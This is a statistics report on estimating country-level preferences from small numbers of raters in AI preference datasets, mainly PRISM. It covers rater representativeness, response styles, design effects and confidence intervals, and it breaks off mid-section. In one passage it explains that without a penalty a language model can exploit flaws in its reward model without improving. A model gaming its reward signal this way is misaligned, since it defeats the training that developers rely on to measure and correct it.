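# Estimating country-level preferences from a few dozen raters per country: uncertainty, multiple comparisons and census reweighting

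## Country preferences and the raters behind them

Preference data record people's judgements of AI systems' answers. A person reads two or more answers to the same question and picks the best one, or gives each a score. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these judgements in bulk to train new models and compare finished ones. Many datasets also note where each person lives or was born, so anyone can average the judgements by country and conclude that people in Mexico prefer a different kind of answer from people in Latvia. Most of those averages are based on a few dozen people or fewer, and many on fewer than twenty.

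In this report, a *rater* is a person who scores or compares AI answers, and a *rating* is one score or comparison. One rater usually gives many ratings.

### How ratings train a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a typical preference record. A rater asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had already left office, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, and the dataset stores the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

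Developers use many such records to train a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between rewards affect the predictions, so adding ten points to every reward would change nothing.

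The reward model then scores the language model's answers in place of the raters, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the language model can otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model without improving.

A reward model trained on everybody's ratings at once gives each answer one score. Where groups want different things, that score is a compromise that leans towards whichever group supplied the most ratings. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one.

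Country is a common way to group people, and developers have begun to train models on that basis. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, train a separate reward model for each of seven countries, and *PALMs* (2026) trains a separate language model for each of five national populations. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) concerns how a model behaves by default. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive questions, and OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It also raised the possibility of "multiple defaults" in future. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, leaving an average of roughly 37 in each of the other 18 countries. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, later turned the same group's judgements into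 criteria for scoring OpenAI's models, and warned that these do not perfectly represent what all people want.

### Population, sample and standard error

The *population* is everyone a statement is about, for instance all adults in Chile. The *sample* is the part of the population that gave ratings. A country-level preference is the average or share we would get if the whole population gave ratings, and we estimate it from the sample.

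Suppose 25 raters from one country each compare the same two answers, A and B, and 15 of them pick A. The estimate is 60%. A different 25 people might have produced 13 votes for A, or 18. The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true value because of this luck alone. For a share p among n raters who each give one rating, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25) = 0.098

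or 9.8 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from 41% to 79%. If researchers drew new samples over and over and computed the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true share. An interval this wide leaves open whether most people in the country prefer A or B.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so halving it takes four times as many people. With 100 raters, the interval would run from 50% to 70%. For one part of their work, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries, an average of 3,000 per country. With 3,000 raters, the interval would run from 58% to 62%.

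All of this arithmetic assumes that the raters are a random draw from the population. Datasets of AI ratings seldom come close to that.

### The PRISM dataset

Outsiders can rarely check who rated a commercial model's answers. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers of major models have virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds since 2022. PRISM is a public exception, and the rest of this report uses it as the running example. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to widen a very narrow pool of raters. The 28 people who gave most of the feedback in one early and influential study all lived in the United States.

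The 1,500 participants joined between 22 November and 22 December 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. All of them filled in a survey about themselves, and 1,396 went on to talk with language models. These raters were asked to have six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to their values, and two about a subject on which people in their community disagree. In each conversation, the rater typed an opening message, received up to four answers from models drawn at random from a set of 21, and scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which raters could not see. The conversation then continued with the top-scoring model, which gave two answers at each further turn. The 1,396 raters produced 68,371 ratings, about 49 each.

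Researchers still rely on PRISM. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), for example, uses it to compare what people say they want from an AI with what they reward in its answers. PRISM's raters are spread unevenly around the world, which is what matters most for country-level work.

| Raters per country of birth | Countries | Raters in total |
|---|---|---|
| 292 to 338 | United States (338), United Kingdom (292) | 630 |
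| 47 to 91 | South Africa (91), Mexico (69), Australia (65), New Zealand (64), Chile (63), Canada (50), Israel (47) | 449 |
| 10 to 19 | 19 countries, from Nigeria and Spain (19 each) down to Slovenia (10) | 284 |
| 2 to 9 | 23 countries, among them India and Japan (9 each) and China (4) | 111 |
| 1 | 23 countries, among them Brazil, Kenya and Colombia | 23 |

Three more raters did not give a country of birth. The list names only 74 birth countries, so the published figure of 75 seems to count their answer as a country. Of the 74 countries, 65 have fewer than 20 raters, 46 have fewer than 10, and 23 have exactly one. The other nine countries, with at least 20 raters each, supply 1,079 of the 1,500 raters. Oh and colleagues built reward models for the seven countries in the table's second row. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom as representing the majority view, and other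 countries for lack of raters.

The pattern has little to do with how many people live in each country. It follows from four features of the recruitment.

- **English.** Raters had to be fluent in English, because the task was in English. They also had to have been born in the country where they lived, a rule that Kirk and colleagues adopted to keep out expatriates.
- **The platform's pool.** About 100,600 Prolific workers met both conditions, and roughly 70% of them were in the United States or the United Kingdom. Every eligible worker in Africa was in South Africa. Iceland had 11.
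- **Country quotas.** To stop the busiest workforces from dominating, the researchers ran separate recruitment studies and set quotas that gave world regions similar numbers. South Africa therefore received the whole African quota, while 23 countries shared the European one. Portugal had 3,284 eligible workers and a final count of 7 raters. New Zealand had 389 eligible workers and ended up with 77.
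- **Census matching.** Prolific could match a sample to the national census, by age, ethnicity and gender, only in the United States and the United Kingdom, and it required at least 300 people to do so. These two samples grew to 386 and 341 people, and even they needed some rebalancing afterwards.

Many of the countries with a handful of raters had no recruitment study of their own. People born in those countries were included because they lived elsewhere and their Prolific profiles were outdated or wrong. A total of 179 raters reported living outside their country of birth, including all 19 born in Nigeria and all nine born in India.

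The raters also differ from the general public in ways that the country counts do not show. About 65% are White, 59% hold a university degree, and 84% had already used a language model in some form. Half are under 35 and only 7% are 65 or older. All are internet users who chose to do this task for £9 an hour.

A researcher repeating the exercise today could recruit from a larger pool. Prolific's *Product Updates* reports over 245,000 active participants and five new countries, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. But Prolific has drawn its participants mainly from OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, so a larger pool does not by itself add raters from Nigeria or India.

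### Three sources of error

The estimate for a country can differ from the true value because of sampling noise, because the raters don't represent its population, or because people in different countries use the rating scale differently. Adding raters reduces only the sampling noise.

The standard error measures **sampling noise**. If 60% of a country's raters prefer an answer, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points for the 338 raters born in the United States and 11 points for the 19 born in Spain. One rater is not enough to estimate it, because one person's answer cannot show how much people in that country differ. Even 100 raters can be too few to rank models. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people at random from PRISM, no clear order emerged among the ten leading models.

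**Unrepresentative raters** cause an error that more recruitment of the same kind leaves in place. Take an invented country where 20% of adults speak fluent English. Among them 70% prefer answer A, and among everyone else 50% do. The true share is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54%. A study that admits only fluent speakers is aiming at 70%, so it is off by 16 points before any luck comes into play. With 25 raters, a typical 95% interval would run from 52% to 88%, which happens to include the truth. With 2,500 raters it would run from 68% to 72% and shut the truth out. The two kinds of error combine as squares:

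typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

The error is 18.4 points with 25 raters and 16.0 points with 2,500. Using a hundred times as many raters reduces the error by only 2.4 points, and the narrow interval makes the wrong estimate look reliable.

Nobody can tell how large this bias is from PRISM alone, because it has no data on the people who did not take part. OpenAI's *democratic inputs to ai grant program update* offers some outside evidence about the bias's direction. It reports that some of the teams OpenAI funded to gather public views found online recruits more optimistic about AI than other people, and that this optimism went with greater support for how AI models behave. A bias of the same size in every country would cancel out in comparisons between countries. The bias from requiring English will not cancel fully, because the requirement excludes few adults in New Zealand and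 a great many in Mexico.

How people use a rating scale affects scores even when the raters perfectly represent their country. Some people favour the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle, and these habits differ on average between countries. In *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) show that on a nine-point scale, two countries with the same average feeling can produce typical answers of 6 and 8, while two countries with different feelings can both produce a 6. They also re-examined a study of 45 countries in which self-reported experiences of love rose with economic development up to a point and then fell. Once they allowed for some countries' preference for extreme answers, the curve flattened and was no longer distinguishable from chance. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness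 across 20 Countries* estimated scale habits directly by having people rate 30 fictional characters. Correcting for those habits changed the countries' ranking.

PRISM's scores show traces of such habits. They pile up at 1 and 100, the ends of the slider, and at 50, where it starts. Language may add to the problem. Harzing (2006), in *Response styles in cross-national mail survey research*, found across 26 countries that people gave more middle answers to questionnaires in English and more extreme answers to questionnaires in their own language. About 41% of PRISM's raters are not native English speakers. A Chilean rater might therefore keep the slider closer to the middle than an Australian with the same opinion, although Harzing studied postal questionnaires and the effect on a slider could be smaller.

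If raters tend to avoid the ends of the slider, adding more raters only measures that habit more precisely. Converting each rater's scores into a ranking removes much of the distortion, because these raters still score the answer they prefer above the other. However, the ranking doesn't record how strongly they preferred it.

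## Deciding what a country's figure measures

The claim that Chileans prefer model A to model B could mean that they gave A a higher average score, or that most of them picked it over B. "Chileans" could be people born in Chile or people who live there. The Chilean raters may also have asked the models about different things from the Mexican or Australian raters in the same table. Choices about the measure, the population and the topics can each change the figure, even with thousands of raters.

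### The quantity

The two simplest figures are the mean score and the share of raters who prefer A to B, and they can favor different answers. Suppose 15 of a country's 25 raters score answer A at 70 and answer B at 65, while the other ten score A at 40 and B at 90. Then 60% of raters prefer A, but B has the higher mean, 75 against 58, because the raters who prefer B do so by a wider margin. The share depends only on how many raters prefer each answer, while the mean also depends on how strongly they prefer it.

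Small gaps between scores are also unreliable, because nobody can place a slider exactly. In 44 cases in PRISM, the same rater happened to score identical answers, and the scores differed by 5.8 points on average. Kirk and colleagues therefore counted a win only when one answer led by more than five points, and they recommend a threshold between five and ten. Under their rule, the five-point leads that the 15 raters gave A count as ties, so B leads by ten wins to none.

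A country-level preference is an average over people, so each person should count once. If ten raters give 20 ratings each, averaging 60, and an eleventh gives 200 ratings, averaging 90, the mean of all the ratings is 75. Averaging each rater's ratings first, and then averaging across raters, gives about 63.

A country's average in PRISM also depends on which ratings it includes. Only the model with the top-scoring opening answer stays in the conversation, so a model's later scores come only from people who already preferred it. Kirk and colleagues compare models using only the scores for opening answers.

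With many models, each rater compares only some of the possible pairs, and a model's raw win rate depends on its opponents. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. The formula is the one that reward models use, but each AI model now has a single strength, s, among a country's raters in place of a reward for each answer:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

An analyst fits it by finding the strengths that make the raters' choices most probable. With only two models, the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's. If A wins 15 times and B wins 10, the difference is ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

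An example with three models shows the benefit. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 1, 0 and −1, so that B beats C 73% of the time and A 27% of the time. If B meets C in 90 of its 100 comparisons and A in the other ten, it will win about 68% of them. If it meets A in 90 and C in ten, it will win about 32%. Its strength is 0 in both cases. The analyst can average B's predicted chances against A and C to report a win rate of 50%, which does not depend on how often B met each opponent.

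The formula gives each model a single strength, so it cannot describe a country where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Strengths, like rewards, also have no natural zero, so analysts have to set one, for example by giving one reference model a strength of 0 in every country. Strengths can therefore show that Chileans favour A over B more than Mexicans do, but not that Chileans like every model less.

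A ranking of models keeps even less information, because it drops the size of the gaps. Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models by several methods, including mean scores and average win rates. The top and bottom of the list were nearly the same under each method, but the models in the middle changed places. When models are almost equal in strength, a tiny change can move one of them several places, so some of the regional results should be read with caution. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among raters from Asia than it did overall, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among raters from Africa. PRISM has only 60 raters born in Asia and 118 born in Africa.

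A model can also rank first without majority support. The model that American raters chose most often won only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three other models. Picking at random would give 25%.

### Who belongs to the country

Datasets define a rater's country by birth, current residence, longest residence or nationality. In PRISM, country of birth and country of residence differ for 177 raters, or 12% (a correction to the 179 given earlier), and three more withheld the information. The choice of definition affects some countries much more than others. Labelling by residence removes Nigeria from PRISM. The dataset has 61 raters living in Israel but only 47 born there, so at least 14 of the residents, or 23%, were born elsewhere.

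Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, propose an order of preference for datasets that record more than one label:

- **Longest residence or birth over current residence.** A recent immigrant may not have had time to take on the values of the new country.
- **Birth over nationality.** Some raters hold several nationalities, and they may report the one that earns the most on crowd-work platforms.

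They also tested the order on data. They grouped raters into cultural zones, which are sets of countries with similar average answers to international values surveys, and checked which country label made the zones best at predicting safety ratings. They compared the labels using the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for model complexity and is better when lower. In PRISM, country of birth scored about 3 points better than country of residence, a small margin, but the two labels agree for 88% of raters, which leaves few raters who can distinguish them. In DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images, country of birth scored about 14 points better than nationality. In NLPositionality, a set of hate-speech ratings, country of longest residence scored less than a point better than current residence, and neither did better than a model that left culture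 out. The case for the order therefore depends more on the reasoning behind it than on these tests.

Country of birth is useful for tracing a rater's cultural background. But a company that wants to know how people in Israel will receive its chatbot needs raters who live there, wherever they were born. A census also counts a country's residents, so country of residence is the natural label for anyone who plans to reweight raters to census totals.

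Grouping raters by country of birth can mislead when all of them have left that country. DIVE's raters were born in 50 countries, but they all lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. PRISM's Nigerian-born raters are also emigrants, so their average is weak evidence of what people in Lagos prefer.

Some researchers avoid the problem by requiring several labels to match. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) asked people in ten countries to judge AI-generated pictures of their own customs. It accepted only raters who were born in the country, held its nationality, had spent most of their first 18 years there and still lived there. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) required raters to be nationals and residents of the country who had lived there for most of their lives. These rules make the label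 clear, but they exclude immigrants, who are part of the population, and shrink the pool of raters. *CulturalFrames* had to drop the residence rule for China to find enough people.

### Which answers each country judges

In a *crossed* design, raters from every country judge the same items. CREHate, a hate-speech dataset by Lee and colleagues, uses this design. Five raters from each of five countries (Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States) labelled each of 1,580 online posts as hateful or not, and the majority decided the country's label. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the United Kingdom. Because each country's raters labelled the same posts, differences in the posts cannot explain the disagreement.

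Crossing also lets researchers check whether countries differ by more than chance. Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post, ignoring country, and measured how often the groups agreed. On average, pairs of countries agreed less than the random groups.

A dataset can be crossed by country without every rater seeing every item. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 173 raters in the United States and India to judge the safety of 990 chatbot conversations. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, but each rater saw only some of the conversations. In the smaller companion set, DICES-350, every rater judged all 350 conversations, so differences between raters cannot come from which conversations they happened to see. All of those raters lived in the United States, so DICES-350 cannot be used to compare countries.

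In some other datasets, only groups larger than a country rated all the same items. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive 4,554 social media comments were. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment. That makes the regions comparable, but each region contains two to four countries. A country with 100 raters, each rating up to 40 comments, supplied at most 4,000 ratings, fewer than one per comment, so two countries in the same region may have rated largely different comments.

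Missing answers can also weaken a crossed design. Davani and colleagues let raters say that they did not understand a comment, and excluded those answers. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this option about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China. The remaining comments therefore differ slightly between regions.

*CulturalFrames* has a *nested* design, in which each country judges its own items. GPT-4o drafted picture requests from descriptions of each country's customs, and 90 to 110 per country remained after checks by models and people. Four image models generated pictures from these requests, and three raters from the relevant country judged each picture. This design is suited to measuring how well Iranians think image models depict Iran, but it cannot show whether Iranians are harder to please than Chileans,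 because the two groups never judged the same picture. *CulturalFrames* reports that raters flagged stereotypes more often in pictures for Japan and Iran. The models may draw those countries in more stereotyped ways, or raters there may be quicker to object, and the ratings fit both explanations.

PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, and its 8,011 conversations began with 7,811 different opening messages. This is realistic, because raters judged models on what they wanted to ask, but a difference between two countries can come entirely from the topics their raters chose.

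Suppose people in countries X and Y have identical tastes. On controversial questions, they give model A an average of 70 and model B an average of 50. On everyday questions, they give A 50 and B 65. The only difference is that 60% of the questions in X are controversial, compared with 20% in Y.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial questions, both countries | 70 | 50 |
| Everyday questions, both countries | 50 | 65 |
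| Overall mean in X (60% controversial) | 62 | 56 |
| Overall mean in Y (20% controversial) | 54 | 62 |
| Either country, with half of each | 60 | 57.5 |

Country X appears to prefer A by six points, and country Y appears to prefer B by eight. Adding raters would make the estimate of this false contrast more precise but would not correct it. Converting the scores to paired choices would not correct it either, because people in Y would still compare A and B mostly on everyday questions.

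In PRISM, as in the example, model rankings varied with the type of conversation, and topics varied by place. The model zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not when raters could choose any subject, and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. Americans asked about abortion more often than raters in any other region, and questions about treaties with indigenous peoples came from Australia and New Zealand.

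The remedy is to average the topics with the same weights in every country, as in the table's last row, but a few dozen raters provide too little data for many topics. If a country has 25 raters who each hold six conversations and see four of PRISM's 21 models at the start of each one, each model receives about 29 opening scores. Kirk and colleagues sorted the prompts into 22 topics, which leaves about one score per model and topic. Grouping the conversations by their three types instead (free choice, values and controversy) leaves about ten per model and type. Kirk and colleagues provide a balanced subset of 1,246 raters who held equal numbers of each type. This removes differences in the mix of types, but Americans may still discuss abortion in their controversy conversations while Chileans discuss Chilean politics.

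Whether to adjust for topic depends on how the figures will be used. A developer choosing a chatbot for country Y should compare the chatbots on Y's own mix of questions and pick B. But the same figures are misleading as evidence that the two countries have different tastes.

### How raters use the scale

Identical answers can reflect different preferences, because people differ in how they use rating scales. Researchers call these habits *response styles*. Raters with an *extreme* style tend to choose the ends of the scale, and those with an *acquiescent* style tend to agree with statements whatever their content. According to *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling*, long-term studies find that these styles are fairly stable within a person, so collecting more ratings from the same people does not average them out.

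Acquiescence matters most when raters are asked how much they agree with a statement. PRISM's opening survey included such questions, such as how much raters agreed that it is important for a model to be factual. The slider for scoring answers had no statement to agree with, although a generous rater can still give every answer a higher score.

Acquiescence also differs between countries. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values and gender roles in Europe, cites earlier work that found higher acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. A higher average for Italy than for Germany on an agreement scale could reflect a greater readiness to agree. The study also notes that acquiescence is more common among older and less educated people. PRISM's raters are mostly young and well educated, so the gap in acquiescence between its Italians and Germans may be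 smaller than in a general survey.

*Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* points out that an extreme style also raises the standard deviation of the scores. This widens a country's confidence interval. The review reports growing evidence that extreme, middle and acquiescent styles are all more common in collectivist cultures, which put the group before the individual. Evidence for links with other cultural traits is less consistent. Because extreme and middle styles pull scores in opposite directions, an analyst cannot tell which way to correct a country's scores just from knowing that it is collectivist.

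Correcting each rater with that rater's own scores is safer. *Centring* subtracts a rater's mean from each of their scores. Dividing the result by the rater's standard deviation also removes differences in spread. The three invented raters below all like answer A best and answer C least.

| Rater | Scores for A, B, C | After centring | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
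| Generous | 90, 80, 70 | +10, 0, −10 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Severe | 40, 30, 20 | +10, 0, −10 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Extreme | 95, 50, 5 | +45, 0, −45 | +1, 0, −1 |

Centring makes the generous and severe raters' scores identical, and dividing by each rater's spread makes the extreme rater's scores match them. Paired choices remove both kinds of difference in one step, since all three raters pick A over B and B over C.

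Each correction may also remove real differences in opinion. The extreme rater may truly find answer C dreadful, and both the division and the paired choices hide that. Centring sets every rater's mean to zero, and so every country's mean too. If people in some country score all the models low because the models serve them badly, centring hides their dissatisfaction. Kirk and colleagues describe this problem with an optimistic and a pessimistic rater, and conclude that one cannot tell from PRISM whether the pessimist uses the slider differently or gets worse answers. They found that raw and normalised scores put the 21 models in the same order, so the correction matters little for ranking models across the whole dataset. But centring makes it impossible to compare countries' overall satisfaction.

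Response styles may not be separate from the opinions a study is meant to measure. *Student assessment of teaching as a source of information* describes research in which several styles shared one underlying factor, which was strongly related to personality. If personality also shapes what people want from a chatbot, correcting for style will remove part of their preference.

To separate scoring style from opinion, researchers need a reference other than the raters' own scores. In one dataset from *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), ordinary raters scored the harmfulness of AI-generated images from 0 to 4, and trained raters judged the same images as safe or unsafe under written guidelines. Using the trained raters' judgments as the reference, an analyst can measure how much higher a group's scores are for images judged unsafe than for those judged safe.

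Only 40 combinations of prompt and answer in PRISM have scores from more than one rater, and many of them are greetings. Eight people said "hello" and received the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. They are unlikely to have held such different views of a greeting, so much of that range probably comes from how they used the slider. A future study could measure differences in slider use directly by giving every rater the same few answers to score.

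Kirk and colleagues write that, in hindsight, making raters rank the answers, or collecting both scores and rankings, might have been better. If a study can collect only one, scores are the safer choice, because an analyst can turn them into a ranking afterwards but cannot recover scores from a ranking.

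## Computing the uncertainty of one country's figure

The formula √(p(1 − p) / n) gives the standard error of a proportion p when each of n raters gives one rating. PRISM's raters gave about 49 ratings each, and counting them as ratings from 49 different people makes the interval much too narrow. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, because someone who likes short answers will repeatedly favor the terser model.

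### Repeated ratings from the same people

A rating has three parts: the country's true mean, the rater's own lean (how far that person's long-run average lies from the country's mean), and a remainder that changes from one rating to the next. Let B be the variance of the leans between raters, and W the variance of the remainders within one rater's ratings. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation that lies between raters:

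ρ = B / (B + W)

If n raters give m ratings each, the leans average out over n people, while the remainders average out over all nm ratings. The variance of the country's mean is therefore

B / n + W / (nm)

An analyst who treats every rating as independent would compute (B + W) / (nm) instead. Dividing the true variance by this naive one gives the *design effect*:

design effect = (mB + W) / (B + W) = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

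The *effective sample size* is the number of ratings divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent ratings that would give the same precision.

Suppose 50 raters each compare models A and B 20 times, A wins about half of the 1,000 comparisons, and ρ is 0.2. The naive 95% interval is ±3.1 percentage points. But the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the effective sample size is about 208 and the correct interval is ±6.8 points. The table shows results for other numbers of ratings and raters.

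| Raters | Ratings each | Total ratings | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | ±13.9 points |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 139 | ±8.3 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 208 | ±6.8 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 240 | ±6.3 points |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 250 | ±6.2 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 556 | ±4.2 points |

More ratings from the same people shrink W / (nm) towards zero but do not change B / n. The effective sample size cannot exceed n / ρ, which is 250 here, so even unlimited ratings from 50 raters would only narrow the interval to about ±6.2 points. Spreading the original 1,000 ratings over 200 people gives a much narrower interval.

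The same limit applies when the rater is a language model. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item ten times, and the ten judgments gave as much information as between one and two independent judgments. For the most repetitive model, ten more judgments would raise the effective number of independent judgments only from 1.116 to 1.123.

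The ceiling also limits which preferences a study can detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives 2.63 / d² as the number of independent judgments needed for a 90% chance of detecting a preference, where d is the preference's distance from 50%. If people truly choose A 56% of the time, the study needs 2.63 / 0.06², or about 731 judgments. With ρ at 0.2, a rater counts as at most five independent judgments, so the study needs at least 147 raters, however many ratings each one gives. A study with 50 raters can reliably detect a preference only if the true share is about 60% or more (or 40% or less). Lee recommends calling a study this small underpowered when it finds no clear winner, because the result is not evidence that the models are equally good.

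Estimates of ρ from real preference data are often above 0.2. Saakyan and colleagues split the variation in several datasets into differences between raters, differences between items and a remainder. Their estimates imply the following values of ρ.

| Ratings | Raters | Ratings each | ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, safety of the chosen model in each conversation | 1,279 | 5.5 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
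| D3CODE, offensiveness of social media comments | 4,075 | 34 | 0.21 | 8.0 |
| Severity, how upsetting 66 harmful topics are | 1,416 | 35 | 0.34 | 12.3 |

These values come from raters in many countries, so some of the variation between raters is variation between countries. That part is small, since grouping the raters by cultural zone reduced the variance between them by only 1% to 5%. Within a single country, ρ is probably almost as high.

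The value of ρ also depends on the figure being estimated. Differences in raters' generosity raise ρ for mean scores but cancel out when models are compared, so ρ can be lower for comparisons. Even a low ρ matters when each person gives many ratings, as *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) points out for clustered data in general. With 49 ratings per rater, a ρ of 0.02 nearly doubles the variance.

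Analysts seldom know ρ precisely, and a few dozen raters are too few to estimate it well. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) therefore recommends treating the number of clusters, here the raters, as the main sample size. In its example, 600 segments of brain recordings, in clusters of 20 with a ρ of 0.6, provide only as much information as about 48 independent segments.

### One yes-or-no answer per rater

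The textbook interval can be wrong even when each rater answers only once and there is no clustering to correct for. The table gives 95% intervals for a country where 60% of the raters prefer A.

| Raters | Prefer A | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 35% to 85% | 36% to 80% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 74% | 46% to 72% |
| 300 | 180 | 54% to 66% | 54% to 65% |

The *Wilson interval* contains every true share that is compatible with the observed one. For each candidate share p, the analyst computes the standard error that p itself would produce and keeps p if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. If the true share were 36%, the standard error with 15 raters would be 12.4 points, and 60% would be just within reach. If it were 80%, the standard error would be 10.3 points, and 60% would again be just within reach. Solving for the two limits gives

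(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed share and z is 1.96. For nine of 15, the middle of the interval is 58%, and the limits lie 22 points on either side.

The textbook formula computes the standard error from the observed share, so its intervals are badly wrong when the raters nearly agree. If all 15 raters prefer A, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the country's preference. The Wilson interval for the same data runs from 80% to 100%. If 14 of the 15 prefer A, the textbook interval extends to 106%.

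The textbook interval also fails when opinion is evenly split. Suppose exactly half of a country prefers A, but only four of 15 raters choose it. The textbook interval runs from 4% to 49% and excludes the true share, while the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 52% and includes it. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often such misses happen. With 15 raters and a true share of 50%, the textbook 95% interval contains that share 88.2% of the time, and the Wilson interval 96.5%.

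The textbook interval's coverage does not improve steadily as raters are added, because the number who prefer A must be a whole number, and small changes in n shift which counts produce an interval that misses the true share. In the same evenly split country, coverage is 95.1% with 17 raters, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, which means it combines the data with a prior, a starting assumption about which values are plausible.

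Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating tests of language models with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals performed well at every size.

### Several ratings per rater

Four methods give an interval when each rater answers more than once, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose six raters in a country each compare models A and B ten times, and they choose A 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 times. A wins 39 of the 60 comparisons, or 65%. The naive interval treats these as 60 independent choices. It runs from 53% to 77%, entirely above 50%, which suggests that the country prefers A.

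The simplest method reduces each rater to a single number:

1. Compute each rater's own average, here the six percentages above.
2. Take the mean of those averages, which is 65%.
3. Divide their standard deviation, 18.7 points, by √6 to get a standard error of 7.6 points.
4. Multiply the standard error by the t value for six raters, 2.57, to get the distance from the mean to each limit.

The interval runs from 45% to 85%. It includes 50%, so the data from these raters don't show which model the country prefers. With the usual 1.96 in place of the t value, the interval would have started just above 50%. The t value is larger because six people give only a rough estimate of how much the population varies. It falls to 2.14 for 15 raters and 2.01 for 50, so the correction matters most for the countries with the fewest raters.

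The t interval works best when the raters' averages follow a bell curve. If most raters are indifferent and a few always choose A, the interval can be unreliable with 15 raters. It also needs at least two raters, and with two the t value is 12.7, which usually makes the interval too wide to be useful.

The *cluster bootstrap* replaces the formula with simulated samples:

1. Draw six raters at random from the six, allowing repeats, and keep all of each drawn rater's ratings.
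2. Compute A's share in this new sample.
3. Repeat the two steps 10,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results.

The bootstrap interval runs from 52% to 78%, about a third narrower than the t interval. The simulated samples vary slightly less than real ones would, and this simple bootstrap has no equivalent of the t value, so for a simple average its interval is about 12% too narrow with 15 raters and 3% too narrow with 50. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often in small samples.

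The bootstrap is still useful because it works for figures that have no simple formula, such as Bradley-Terry strengths or a model's rank. It has to resample whole raters, because resampling individual ratings would split up each person's answers and produce the naive interval again.

*Cluster-robust standard errors* make the correction with a formula that also works in regressions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains it for tests of language models. Applied to raters, it goes as follows:

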